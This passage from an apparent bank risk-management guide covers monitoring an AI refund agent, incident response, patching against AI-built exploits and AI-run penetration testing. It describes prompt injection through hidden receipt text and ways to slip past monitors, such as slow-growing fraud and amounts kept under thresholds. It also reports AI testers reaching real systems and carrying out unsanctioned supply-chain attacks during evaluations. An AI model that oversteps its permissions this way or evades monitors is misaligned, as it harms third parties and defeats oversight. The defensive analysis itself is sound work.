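AI may also make full exercises cheaper. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites research by CREST, an accreditation body for security testers, which found that 81 per cent of firms that provide threat-led tests had moved beyond experimenting with AI, though they gave it limited autonomy. If automation shortens the search for a way in, a bank could afford to run exercises more often. Automation would save less on the other work, because people still have to plan the safeguards, supervise the attack and go through the results with the staff who missed it.

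## Monitoring AI systems for anomalies and responding to alerts

In the invented exercise, an alert about refunds just under S$500 appeared 20 minutes after the first bad refund, but the bank took 78 hours to stop the attack. An alert is useful only if staff can tell it from false alerts and know what they are allowed to do about it. Both are harder with an AI agent than with most software, because an agent that obeys a hidden instruction orders a refund just as it does about 6,000 times in an ordinary month, without crashing or reporting an error.

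### What MAS asks firms to monitor

Section 12 of the TRM Guidelines already applies to the card-dispute agent. Under it, MAS expects a firm to set up a security operations centre, a team that watches for signs of attack, or to buy the service. The firm should collect, review and keep system logs, and protect them from unauthorised access. It should also draw up a baseline profile of each system's routine activity, update it regularly, and compare current activity with it. MAS wants firms to look for patterns across several logs and to report suspicious activity promptly to the people responsible. It also asks them to consider software that learns how each user normally behaves. A bank could use such software to monitor the agent's login as well as employees' logins.

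Section 14.3 calls for real-time monitoring that identifies and blocks suspicious online transactions. The fraud-scoring model does this monitoring, so the bank also has to monitor the model.

In June 2026, MAS proposed amendments to the TRM Notices that would legally require financial institutions to monitor critical systems continuously. According to Rajah & Tann Asia, institutions would need at least defined indicators, thresholds that trigger alerts, and response procedures that match the possible impact. The requirement would probably cover the fraud model but not the dispute agent.

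ASIFMA (2026) replied to the proposals on 31 July. Its members supported better monitoring but worried that MAS might expect it to catch everything, including attacks through undiscovered flaws. That worry is fair, because no monitor catches every attack. The members also asked for freedom to choose their own tools and thresholds, and to start with their most critical systems. But a firm that sets its own thresholds can set them so high that no alert ever appears. MAS could allow the freedom and ask each firm to show, with planted attacks, that its alerts work.

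ASIFMA also pointed out that firms often can't see how a supplier monitors its own systems, and asked MAS to accept contractual assurances and other controls instead. This lack of visibility is less of a problem for the dispute agent because every account lookup and refund order passes through the bank's own systems, even though the bank can't watch the computers that run the model.

*Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024), an information paper from MAS, also covers monitoring. It describes good practices at selected banks, which MAS said should generally apply to other institutions. MAS's announcement of the draft AI guidelines, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), listed oversight, risk management systems, life-cycle controls and capabilities. If Sections 3 to 6 of the final guidelines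 follow that order, the monitoring expectations are in Section 5, with the other life-cycle controls. A bank that did no monitoring until that section's deadline in October 2028 would be disregarding Section 12 of the TRM Guidelines for two years.

### What to record

Suppose the bank has now added the dispute agent to its banking app, where customers also ask about charges they don't recognise. The agent handles 200,000 sessions a month, of which about 6,500 are still refund claims. For each session the bank needs these records:

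| Record | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Customer's messages, original receipt and the text extracted from it | Whether someone hid an instruction in the image |
| Policy passages retrieved, with their version | Whether someone had changed a rule |
| Full prompt and the model's output | Whether the refund order came from the model |
| Tool calls and results, including rejected calls | What the agent looked up, and how often an attack failed first |
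| The login's permissions at the time | What else the attacker could have done |
| Versions of the model, standing instructions and filters | Whether the trouble began with a change |

The software around the model should write these records, because the model's description of its own actions may be false. All records from a session, including those in the payment system, need the same session number. Without it, the bank cannot match refunds to model outputs and loses its best way to spot a thief who sends orders with a stolen login.

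A full log is also a risk to customers. Three months of logs would hold about 600,000 conversations, so a thief who copied them would get far more than an attacker could extract through the agent. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act sets no fixed retention period, but an organisation must stop keeping personal data once it no longer needs it for the original purpose or for any legal or business reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits how much personal data a firm may hold and for how long.

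The bank could keep the full text for 90 days and a short record of each refund for two years, including its amount, merchant and model version. It would keep sessions under investigation until the case closed. In the short records, software could replace each card number with the same code every time it appears, so analysts could still see that five claims involved one card. Deleting the numbers would prevent this and might also remove evidence, such as an account number in a hidden instruction.

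The AI staff assistant raises a different privacy problem because employees may ask it about sick leave or how to report a manager. Automated rules can check all these sessions, but a person should need a colleague's approval to read one.

### Baselines and drift

The bank should take its baseline from a period when it knew which version of the agent was running and had recently tested it. The period must be long enough to include paydays and weekends. Useful figures for the agent include refunds per day, the share of claims granted, accounts opened per claim and rejected tool calls. Before the bank uses the baseline, someone should read a random sample of sessions from the period, because any fraud already under way would otherwise be treated as normal.

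Lenders have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people whose records trained a credit model. The bank divides a quantity into bands and compares each band's current share, *a*, with its share in the baseline, *b*:

PSI = Σ (*a* − *b*) × ln(*a*/*b*)

A band adds a positive amount to the total if its share has risen or fallen, and nothing otherwise. As a rule of thumb, a total below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change. The total depends partly on how the bank draws the bands.

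Suppose a gang with 100 card accounts uses each account to obtain two false refunds of S$499 in a month, staying within the monthly limit. The honest refunds are the same as in the baseline month.

| Size of refund | Baseline month | Current month | Added to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under S$50 | 3,600 (60.0%) | 3,600 (58.1%) | 0.001 |
| S$50 to S$199 | 1,800 (30.0%) | 1,800 (29.0%) | 0.000 |
| S$200 to S$449 | 480 (8.0%) | 480 (7.7%) | 0.000 |
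| S$450 to S$500 | 120 (2.0%) | 320 (5.2%) | 0.030 |
| Total | 6,000 | 6,200 | 0.031 |

The gang has taken S$99,800, but the index is less than a third of the level that would prompt anyone to investigate. If an airline collapsed instead and thousands of customers claimed for cancelled flights, the four shares might become 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. The index would then be 0.32 without any attack.

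Drift alone is therefore poor evidence for or against an attack. A few hostile cases barely change the overall shares, and a large change usually has a cause other than an attack. Drift is still worth measuring, because a large change means that the last test results may no longer apply. For the fraud-scoring model, the bank can calculate the index on the scores, but a thief who evades the model gets an ordinary score, so the scores still look normal.

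### Rules on actions and models that review behaviour

The bank can find the gang that the index missed by simply counting refunds between S$450 and S$500. If these average 120 a month and vary only by chance, the standard deviation is about 11, the square root of 120. A month with 320 is 18 standard deviations above average, and if the bank counted daily, it would see the excess within days.

Rules like this one follow from the threat model and work however the attacker words a hidden instruction. They can't catch an attack that nobody foresaw, and a gang that guesses which amounts the rule flags can claim S$449 instead. Rules that compare an action with independent facts are harder to avoid, since a refund order without a matching duplicate charge, for example, is wrong at any amount.

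A second language model can review whole sessions for problems the rules don't cover, checking whether the agent's actions fit the customer's request. For example, it might flag a session in which a customer spends 20 messages persuading the agent that she works for the bank. The same messages may also mislead the reviewing model. The bank can run a second review on the tool calls and card records alone, which an attacker can't write to as freely, but this review won't show how the attack worked.

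Published tests show that such monitors can stop many attacks but also seriously disrupt ordinary work. In *AgentDojo* (2024), Debenedetti and colleagues tested agents on simulated tasks, including banking. A separate detector cut the success rate of injection attacks on an agent using GPT-4o, a model since superseded, from 58 to 8 per cent. But the detector also blocked harmless text, so the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 69 to 41 per cent, a drop that a bank would not tolerate for long.

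*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from using models to screen the inputs and outputs of Anthropic's Claude. The share of attempts that bypassed its safeguards fell from 86 to 4.4 per cent, while the refusal rate for ordinary requests rose by 0.38 percentage points. At that rate, the dispute agent would turn away about 760 sessions with honest customers a month. The bank's task is also harder, because a false refund claim looks more like normal business than a request for help with a chemical weapon does. Neither result shows how a monitor would perform against adaptive attacks like those of Nasr and colleagues.

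Fraud detection has a longer record of tests on real data. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), Dal Pozzolo and colleagues used more than 75 million card payments made over three years. They judged detectors by how many of each day's top alerts were real frauds, because investigators can check only a few. Investigators report their findings within days, but the bank learns about most other frauds only when customers complain weeks later. Training a separate model on each of these sources and combining their scores produced more precise alerts than training one model on all the data. A bank should therefore record the result of every alert its staff check, including false alarms.

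### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 20 of the dispute agent's 200,000 monthly sessions are hostile, and a detector catches 90 per cent of these but wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the rest. It would produce 18 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones a month, so about one alert in 57 would be real. At ten minutes each, checking the alerts would occupy about one full-time employee, who may well start closing them without reading them because so few are real.

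Catching all 20 hostile sessions would hardly help, because still only about 2 per cent of alerts would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.05 per cent would raise that share to 15 per cent. Hostile sessions are so rare that false alarms from legitimate ones make up most of the workload. Card fraud is a little easier to monitor because it is more common. A widely used public set of European card payments contains 492 frauds among 284,807 payments, about 17 times the rate of hostile sessions in this example. With the original false-alarm rate, about 24 per cent of the detector's alerts on those payments would be real.

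The bank can narrow the search to sessions in which the agent orders a refund. Suppose the agent does so in 10 of the 20 hostile sessions. The detector catches nine of the 10 hostile refunds and raises about 30 false alerts among 6,000 honest ones, so 23 per cent of alerts are real. The other hostile sessions have not cost any money, and staff can review alerts from sessions without refunds once a week for new kinds of attack. The improvement depends on the false-alarm rate staying at 0.5 per cent. Receipts contain a lot of odd text, and if the rate on refund claims were 2 per cent, only 7 per cent of alerts would be real.

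Combining signals also helps. Suppose a second rule, on new accounts that claim close to the limit, flags 60 per cent of hostile sessions and 2 per cent of honest ones. If the two signals are independent within each group, requiring both leaves about 11 true alerts and 20 false ones, so 35 per cent of alerts are real. However, the bank then misses nine hostile sessions instead of two. Independence is also doubtful. If the second rule flagged 20 per cent of the honest sessions that the detector had wrongly flagged, there would be 200 false alerts and only 5 per cent of all alerts would be real.

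Limits on refunds reduce the loss from a missed attack, so the detector may not need to be as sensitive. Suppose a stricter alert setting catches 12 of the 20 hostile sessions and raises only 40 false alerts. If staff time costs S$40 an hour, checking its alerts costs about S$350 a month, compared with S$6,800 for the original setting. The original setting catches six more hostile sessions, but if each could yield only one refund of up to S$500, the bank would spend an extra S$6,450 to save at most S$3,000.

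That calculation would be wrong for a data leak, where one session might expose many customers and a refund limit would not help. It also leaves out what the bank could learn from a missed session about an attack that a gang might repeat. The bank can use the strict setting for refunds and still alert on every lookup of an account other than the customer's own.

The 90 per cent detection rate is an estimate, which the bank can check by planting hostile sessions from test accounts. Reading unflagged sessions wouldn't work, because a random sample of 500 would almost certainly contain neither of the two missed attacks. If the detector caught 90 of 100 planted sessions, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 82 to 95 per cent, but only for attacks of that kind, and a real gang may use another.

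### Attackers who change slowly

Updating baseline profiles regularly, as MAS advises, can let patient attackers avoid detection. Suppose an alert appears only when the number of refunds between S$450 and S$500 rises by 20 per cent from the previous month. A gang that increases the number by 15 per cent a month would never trigger it. Starting from 120 a month, refunds would reach about 640 a month after a year, and more than 500 of those would be false.

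The bank can keep a second, fixed baseline from the period of its last full test. With the same 20 per cent allowance, this baseline would produce an alert in the second month. Growth in legitimate claims will also trigger alerts, so the bank should measure near-limit refunds per thousand claims. It should change the fixed baseline only after someone has explained the increase.

An even more patient gang might add ten false refunds a month, which is within normal variation. Over a year, the bank would see 1,560 near-limit refunds where it expected 1,440. The annual standard deviation is only about 38, so a running total would reveal the excess even though it would not stand out in any single month. The gang would have taken almost S$60,000 by then. This is also the reason to keep short refund records for longer than the full conversations.

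### Stopping the agent and keeping the evidence

Some attacks happen too fast for anyone to read an alert in time. Rajah & Tann Asia describes agents as acting too fast for practical human intervention, and the Financial Stability Board has warned that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed", according to The Business Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). A checkpoint like the one proposed in SAFR can reject an action before it happens.

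The bank can also have the payment system stop all the agent's refunds when the daily total reaches a set amount. The agent normally makes about 200 refunds a day, averaging S$80 each, for a total of about S$16,000. A stop at S$32,000 would limit the stolen-login theft in the threat model, which could otherwise cost S$500,000 in a night. An attacker could trigger the stop to disrupt the service, so the bank needs enough staff to take over refunds.

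The right emergency action depends on the attack. For a doctored receipt, the analyst on duty can withdraw the refund tool and have the agent pass claims to staff. If a thief has stolen the login, the bank has to cancel its credentials, because pausing the model won't stop orders that don't come from it. If the agent is revealing other customers' transactions, it must stop replying altogether. If someone has changed the refund policies, the bank has to restore the policy folder, because staff who take over from the agent will follow the same false rule until it does.

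Processing every claim by hand would take more than three full-time employees. The bank should choose these employees in advance and let them practise. It can use a notice in the app to direct general questions about charges to its telephone line.

Before anyone repairs the agent, the bank should suspend automatic log deletion and copy the prompts, the policy folder and the settings. It should ask the software firm and the model's host to preserve their logs and keep the same model version available. Otherwise investigators may be unable to reproduce the attack.

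MAS's proposed Notices would require procedures for collecting and preserving evidence. ASIFMA objected that applying this to every IT incident would be disproportionate, since firms usually need evidence only for security or regulatory investigations. Making a full forensic copy after every server failure would waste time, but when four refund orders fail in a row, the bank doesn't know at first whether the cause is an attack or a software fault, and the prompts may be gone before it finds out. Routine logging solves most of this problem with little work, and the bank can leave forensic copying until it has reason to suspect an attack.

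In the TRM Guidelines, MAS also expects the firm to establish the full extent of the damage and which weakness allowed it. For the dispute agent, that means searching old receipts for similar hidden text, because earlier attacks may have succeeded without raising an alert. The bank should then add the attack to its saved tests and share the pattern with other banks through the information-sharing groups that MAS encourages firms to join. It can restore the agent in stages, starting with a S$50 limit.

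### Reporting deadlines

Deadlines run while the bank is still investigating. The main ones in Singapore and the European Union are:

| | Singapore | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | TRM Notices: severe and widespread effect on operations, or material effect on service to customers | DORA: incidents that meet its criteria for "major" |
| First notice | Within 1 hour of discovery | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it |
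| Later reports | Cause and impact within 14 days of discovery | Update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the latest update |
| Personal data | Within 3 days of assessing a breach as notifiable, such as one affecting 500 people or more | Within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk |

If an EU firm classifies an incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that classification to report it. A Singapore firm should also check MAS's circular on incident reporting of 16 December 2025 and its separate notices on data breaches, which appear in RegAlert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Singapore*.

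The false refunds may fall outside the main rules. A theft of S$99,800 that leaves the service running may not materially affect customers, and it is below the €100,000 loss that counts towards a major incident under DORA. A leak of 2,000 customers' transactions would exceed the 500-person threshold in Singapore. The bank should make these comparisons with its lawyers before an incident and record the results in the response plan.

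ASIFMA's members opposed a fixed one-hour deadline for reporting incidents because early reports may be wrong, and contrasted it with 24 hours under DORA and new UK rules. That comparison leaves out DORA's four-hour limit. The members wanted the deadline to run only from when a firm judges an incident material. They gave the example of a trivial database error that staff expect a routine restart to fix. If the restart fails, the error becomes serious, and the firm may already have missed a deadline that ran from the first fault.

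The example is a good reason not to count from the first fault. Counting from the firm's own judgement can start the count too late, because a bank whose analyst closes the alert by mistake, as in the exercise, can take days to make that judgement. DORA's rules have some of this weakness too. A bank can correct for it by setting its own deadline for the judgement, for example two hours after any alert that involves customers' money or data. ASIFMA also asked that early reports focus on the effect on the firm, because suppliers may not yet have explained what went wrong. An early notice about the dispute agent could state when the bad refunds began, how many customers they affected and that the bank has withdrawn the refund tool, and leave the cause for the later report.

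## Setting the pace of testing and patching when attackers use AI

A bank that patches its servers once a month can no longer safely rely on attackers needing longer than that to build an exploit, the code or method that turns a software flaw into a break-in. On 15 April 2026, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned that frontier models can reportedly cut the time needed to find flaws and build exploits from months to hours, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA advisory on risks associated with frontier AI models* (2026). The agency had seen no sign of such misuse at the time.

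AI systems are affected too, because most of an AI system is ordinary software. The card-dispute agent depends on a login service, the payment system and a program that reads receipts. An attacker might use a flaw in the receipt reader to take over its server and rewrite the text of every receipt before it reaches the model. Patches can also change how the agent behaves. An updated receipt reader may pick up faint text that it used to miss, so the bank has to replay its saved injection attacks after each patch.

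### Results from simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can hack simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, involves 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model from Anthropic, became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that a newer version later succeeded in six of ten attempts.

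That network was small and weakly defended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It followed many recommended practices and had no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of US$168 in model usage. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about US$50. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and US$429.

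GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which puts the 95 per cent lower bound on its success rate at about 78 per cent. That bound applies only to this network and cannot be used to estimate how many banks the model could break into.

The test conditions also favoured the models, because AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with safeguards on, Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help. If each request had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made ten would have a 59 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. However, OpenAI also monitors use and sets tighter limits on accounts it considers risky.

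KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists the other conditions. A configuration error gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended, but no login credentials. Nobody was watching the network or responding to the attack. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which reviewed the design, cautioned against taking the result as proof that AI "can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

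A bank with alert defenders has an advantage that Zero Energy lacked. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that in separate tests the model scored 100 per cent on finding and exploiting flaws but only 52 per cent on evasion, about the same as its predecessor. The model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. But this advantage depends on someone acting on the alerts. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at 6 pm on a Friday would be over by 9.30 the next morning, whereas the bank in the invented exercise on the dispute agent took 78 hours to switch off one tool.

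The important measure for patching is how quickly a model can exploit a newly discovered flaw. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39 per cent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is closer to what a bank faces on the day a fix comes out, and it is still high enough to matter when a single supplier's update may contain hundreds of fixes.

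### Attacks on real organisations

Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September 2026, but that there was no comparable rise in attacks. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the attackers used agent software originally written for red teaming, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

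The attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought that good basic security could have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The tools were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may be stealthier. For now, a forgotten access key is a greater risk to a bank than a new kind of attack.

Stronger tools will probably reach criminals within months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's monitoring, trail the best closed models in hacking by four to six months, according to AISI reporting cited by KBY Technologies. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the lag at about seven months on The Last Ones. Counting four to seven months from AISI's November test of GPT-6.2 Astra, open-weight models would match it between March and June 2027. The NCSC expects open models to reach comparable ability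 in 2027.

### What supervisors have asked for

MAS issued its advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April 2026, two days after the Cyber Security Agency issued its own. Waystone's summary lists six measures, several of them familiar, such as multi-factor authentication for privileged accounts, network segmentation and backups that nobody can alter. MAS also wants firms to check whether their patching policies can keep up with AI and whether their security teams could handle many more attacks. It encourages firms to use AI in threat modelling and penetration testing.

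In early May MAS met the chief executives of major institutions, and the Cyber Security Agency urged owners of critical infrastructure to commission a board-level review, according to *MAS bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026). On 28 July MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced a joint taskforce (*MAS and ABS establish taskforce to strengthen cyber and technology resilience*, Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026). The taskforce will share examples of AI in cyber defence, run trials of advanced AI tools and develop guidance on controls, according to *MAS and ABS Establish AI Risk Taskforce* (Charltons Quantum).

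The European Supervisory Authorities for banking, insurance and securities warn in their joint statement of 31 July 2026, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks*, that annual penetration tests may no longer be enough. They suggest continuous scanning and automated patching for high-risk systems. They also report that the ECB has told the chief executives of significant banks to deal promptly with open findings from earlier inspections and from its 2024 cyber stress test.

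In the United States, the Treasury Secretary and the Federal Reserve's chair called in the largest banks in April to discuss Mythos. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* that the Federal Reserve would keep considering its supervisory approach, but she announced no new cyber requirement. The NCSC, which does not supervise banks, addressed its advice of 1 December to all UK organisations.

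| Statement | Reminder of existing practice | What goes further | New legal duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS advisory | Authentication, segmentation, backups | Check patching and staffing against AI-speed attacks; use AI in defence | No |
| European authorities' statement | Asset inventories, least privilege, threat modelling | Scan continuously; automate urgent patches; test more than yearly | No |
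| Singapore taskforce | None | Guidance still to come | No |
| Federal Reserve speech | Existing risk frameworks | None yet | No |
| NCSC advice | Passkeys, backups, incident exercises | Patch internet-facing systems in hours; redo risk analyses from 2025 or earlier | No |

The European authorities state that the examples in their annex add no requirements. These statements still matter to a bank because many of its existing duties depend on the level of risk. MAS expects controls to match the threats a firm faces, so a patching policy that was adequate in 2024 may fall short today even though the TRM Guidelines haven't changed. The amendments MAS has proposed to the TRM Notices, by contrast, would be binding.

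### A monthly patch cycle against a three-day exploit

If a bank patches its internet-facing servers every 30 days and software makers release fixes on random days, each fix waits 15 days on average. Releasing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. If the bank patches every *T* days and an exploit appears *e* days after the fix, attackers can use the flaw for an average of (*T* − *e*)²/(2*T*) days. If *e* is greater than *T*, the bank always patches before the exploit appears.

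| Exploit appears | Patching every 30 days | Every 7 days | Every day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days after the fix | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 days after | 12.2 days | 1.1 days | 0 |
| 12 hours after | 14.5 days | 3.0 days | 3 hours |

If attackers took two months to develop an exploit, monthly patching would be fast enough. If they took three days, nine in ten flaws would be open to attack before the bank patched them. With 40 serious fixes needed on the servers each year, attackers would then have an average of 1.3 usable flaws on any given day. Weekly patching would reduce that to about 0.13. If exploits took only 12 hours to develop, weekly patching would still leave each flaw open to attack for three days on average, which supports the NCSC's advice to patch internet-facing systems "within hours (rather than days)".

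Patching quickly can also cause outages, since some fixes break things. If one fix in 100 did so, the bank would have an outage about every two and a half years. It might last half an hour if the bank had practised its rollback, but could otherwise last a day, far beyond the four hours a year that MAS allows for a critical system. The European authorities advise firms that automate patching to decide which patches and systems to include, and to prepare tests, monitoring and rollback procedures. The bank could patch one server in ten, run its automated tests, monitor for an hour and then patch the rest.

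A workable policy might allow 24 hours to patch any internet-facing flaw with a known exploit, seven days for other serious internet-facing flaws and 30 days for flaws in internal systems. The 30-day limit is safe only if the bank has divided its network so that an intruder can't easily move between systems. In Zero Energy, the models began with some internal access and then moved through the network.

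### When no patch exists

There may be no patch because the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw (a zero-day) or no longer supports the product. MAS's advisory suggests compensating controls in the meantime, such as virtual patching, in which a firewall or similar device blocks requests that would trigger the flaw. The bank should treat a virtual patch as temporary because it usually blocks only particular forms of an attack, and an attacker using AI can try hundreds of variations with little effort. Testers should try such variations themselves before the bank relies on the virtual patch.

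Blocking access to the flaw is more dependable. If the receipt reader had a flaw in handling one image format, the bank could refuse that format and ask a few customers to resend their receipts. It could also move the reader to a machine with no connection to the payment system. The NCSC suggests putting many internet-facing systems behind a corporate VPN or identity checks, though a service for the public has to stay reachable. The NCSC also advises replacing or removing old internet-facing systems that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assuming until then that an attacker may already be inside.

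Prompt injection is a permanent flaw with no patch, so the bank should maintain the duplicate-charge check as carefully as it maintains the agent.

### Ranking findings when there are too many

AI also finds flaws faster than many firms can repair them. According to the NCSC's chief executive, the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand flaws in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A bank that worked through such a list by severity score alone would spend much of its time on flaws that attackers can't reach.

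The bank could first ask whether an outsider can reach the flaw, either over the internet or by sending a file that the system will open, then whether anyone has a working exploit and what an attacker would gain. Out of 1,000 findings, perhaps 120 are reachable, 30 of those have a working exploit, and 12 of those 30 lead to payments or customer data. Those 12 need repair within hours. The other 18 can follow within days, and then the 90 reachable flaws without an exploit. The bank should check daily whether an exploit has appeared for any of those 90.

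This method can miss attacks that combine several minor flaws. The NCSC noted that the most capable models could find and carry out a complex attack path, so the bank should also map the routes to its most valuable systems. A scanner may rate a service account's excess permissions as a minor finding, but if four of the five routes to the payment system pass through that account, cutting those permissions blocks all four.

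### Which tests to run more often

The bank can run a test more often if software can do most of the work. A possible timetable is:

| Test | Usual pace | New pace |
|---|---|---|
| Scan for exposed services and known flaws | Monthly | Continuous |
| Check of every login's permissions | Yearly | Nightly, by script |
| Replay of saved attacks on the dispute agent | After a model change | Nightly, and after each patch |
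| Penetration test by AI, on a copy | None | Weekly, and before each release |
| Penetration test by people | Yearly, and after a major change | No change |
| Recovery from backup | Yearly | Quarterly |
| Adversary simulation | Every 24 months | No change |

Continuous scanning can't replace penetration testing, because a scanner mostly finds known flaws. The weekly AI-run test looks for new ones and ways to combine them. Adversary simulation can stay at its present pace, with the quarterly drills in between.

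### Penetration testing by AI

The ability that makes frontier models dangerous also makes them useful for testing. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, a weekly test would cost about US$8,700 a year in model usage. Some other models cost far less to run. The Decoder reports that one 100-million-token attempt on AISI's ranges cost about US$85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, US$46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and US$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are costs per attempt, so a cheap model may be poor value if it stops halfway.

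Staff time will probably cost more than the model. If each weekly run produced ten findings and each took two hours to confirm, checking them would take about half of one person's working week. The bank might also get worse results than AISI did, because safeguards on its account may block some of the necessary steps. Before relying on a tool, the bank should plant 20 known flaws in a copy of its systems and count how many the tool finds.

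People are still better placed to judge what a finding means for the business. An AI tester might discover that the payment system accepts a refund order twice, but a fraud investigator would know which gangs could profit and how they would move the money. People can also phone the helpdesk and talk to the staff who approve large claims. Zero Energy had no real users, so its results are no evidence that a model could do this part of the work.

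An AI tester may also attack something it has no permission to attack. Martin reported in September that, during the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. AISI found unsanctioned behaviour by AI agents during its own comparison of two ranges, which involved seven models and 122 runs, and has since changed the security of its test environment. In simulations, AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target through its suppliers or the software it depends on.

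For the dispute agent, the obvious supply-chain target is the software firm that provides it. A bank that told an AI tester to "find any way to obtain a refund" could end up attacking that firm without permission. As well as the limited permissions, short-lived credentials and rehearsed shutdown that the Australian guidance on test environments recommends, the bank needs:

- A firewall that lets the tester reach only the listed test systems, with no general internet access.
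- A copy that contains no real credentials.
- A cap on time, spending and the number of requests per minute.
- A complete log, kept where the tester can't change it.
- A person who approves any exploit on a live system.

The bank can use a decoy to check these limits without harming anyone outside the bank. It could place a server outside the permitted scope, behind the same firewall, and leave a password for it in a folder that the tester will search. An attempt to log in would show that the tester did not follow its instructions, and a successful login would show that the firewall had failed too.

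### Early access to restricted models

Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous to release widely, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore urges banks to fix security gaps amid Mythos AI fears* (2026). Bowman said banks of all sizes have told US regulators they are concerned about access to Mythos. Singapore MPs asked whether their government had access to such models.

The argument for giving banks early access is that they could find and repair their own flaws before criminals get a similar tool. The argument is strongest for software that a bank wrote itself, because no outside supplier will search it for flaws. A lead of several months would be worth much more than one of a few days. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave the model to a limited set of organisations first but planned to release it to paying customers over the following days. A bank might find serious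 flaws in that time but could hardly repair many.

The main argument against giving banks early access to restricted AI models is that each additional user creates another opportunity for someone to steal or misuse that access. The list of unrepaired flaws would also be valuable to a thief. Large banks would probably get access before small ones, which could push attackers towards the small ones. Finding flaws is also of limited use to a bank that can't fix them in time. If a restricted model found 200 serious flaws and the bank could repair five a week, it would repair only 130 of them during a six-month lead.

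Some firms have a stronger case than others for early access to the restricted model. If 50 banks use the same payment software, its maker should get access before any of them, because one repair would protect all 50. Banks could use the model on code they wrote themselves, in a controlled environment and with the staff to make repairs. The trials planned by Singapore's taskforce could let smaller banks benefit from the results without each holding its own account.

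## Showing a supervisor that the work was done and that it worked

A supervisor may examine the card-dispute agent a year after the bank tested it, when the supplier has replaced the model twice and some of the testers have left. For each AI system, the bank should therefore keep a file that lets someone who took no part in the work check what the bank tested, what it found and what it did next.

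### What the file should contain

The file begins with the system's inventory entry. Banks' entries generally include approvals, the names of developers and validators, and any waivers, according to MAS's information paper *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*. A waiver is permission to depart from the bank's own rules, so a reviewer will want to know who gave it and why. MAS found that a few banks still kept their AI inventories in spreadsheets, where entries more easily go out of date.

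The threat model comes next, with the date of every change, and then the test plan. The plan also needs a date, because a pass mark proves little if the bank chose it after seeing the results.

The raw results take up most of the file. MAS reports that banks want documentation detailed enough for an independent party to reproduce the work. For a fraud model that the bank trained itself, this includes the data, code, software versions, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). With these, a reviewer can retrain the model and should get the same results.

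Nobody can reproduce a test of the dispute agent that exactly, because the agent's output varies between runs. The bank should keep every prompt, output, tool call and entry in the dummy payment ledger, together with the model version and settings. A reviewer can then recount the successful attacks and, while that model version is still available, rerun part of the test. In the invented test, four wordings produced 30 bad refund orders in 200 attempts. If the reviewer repeated those attempts, a count of about 16 to 44 bad orders would be consistent with the first result.

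For each finding, the file should give the severity, the reason for that rating, the repair and the retest. If the bank accepts a remaining risk, the file should name the person who accepted it, the amount at stake and the date or event that ends the acceptance. It should also contain the monitoring reports, the board papers and the minutes of the board's decisions.

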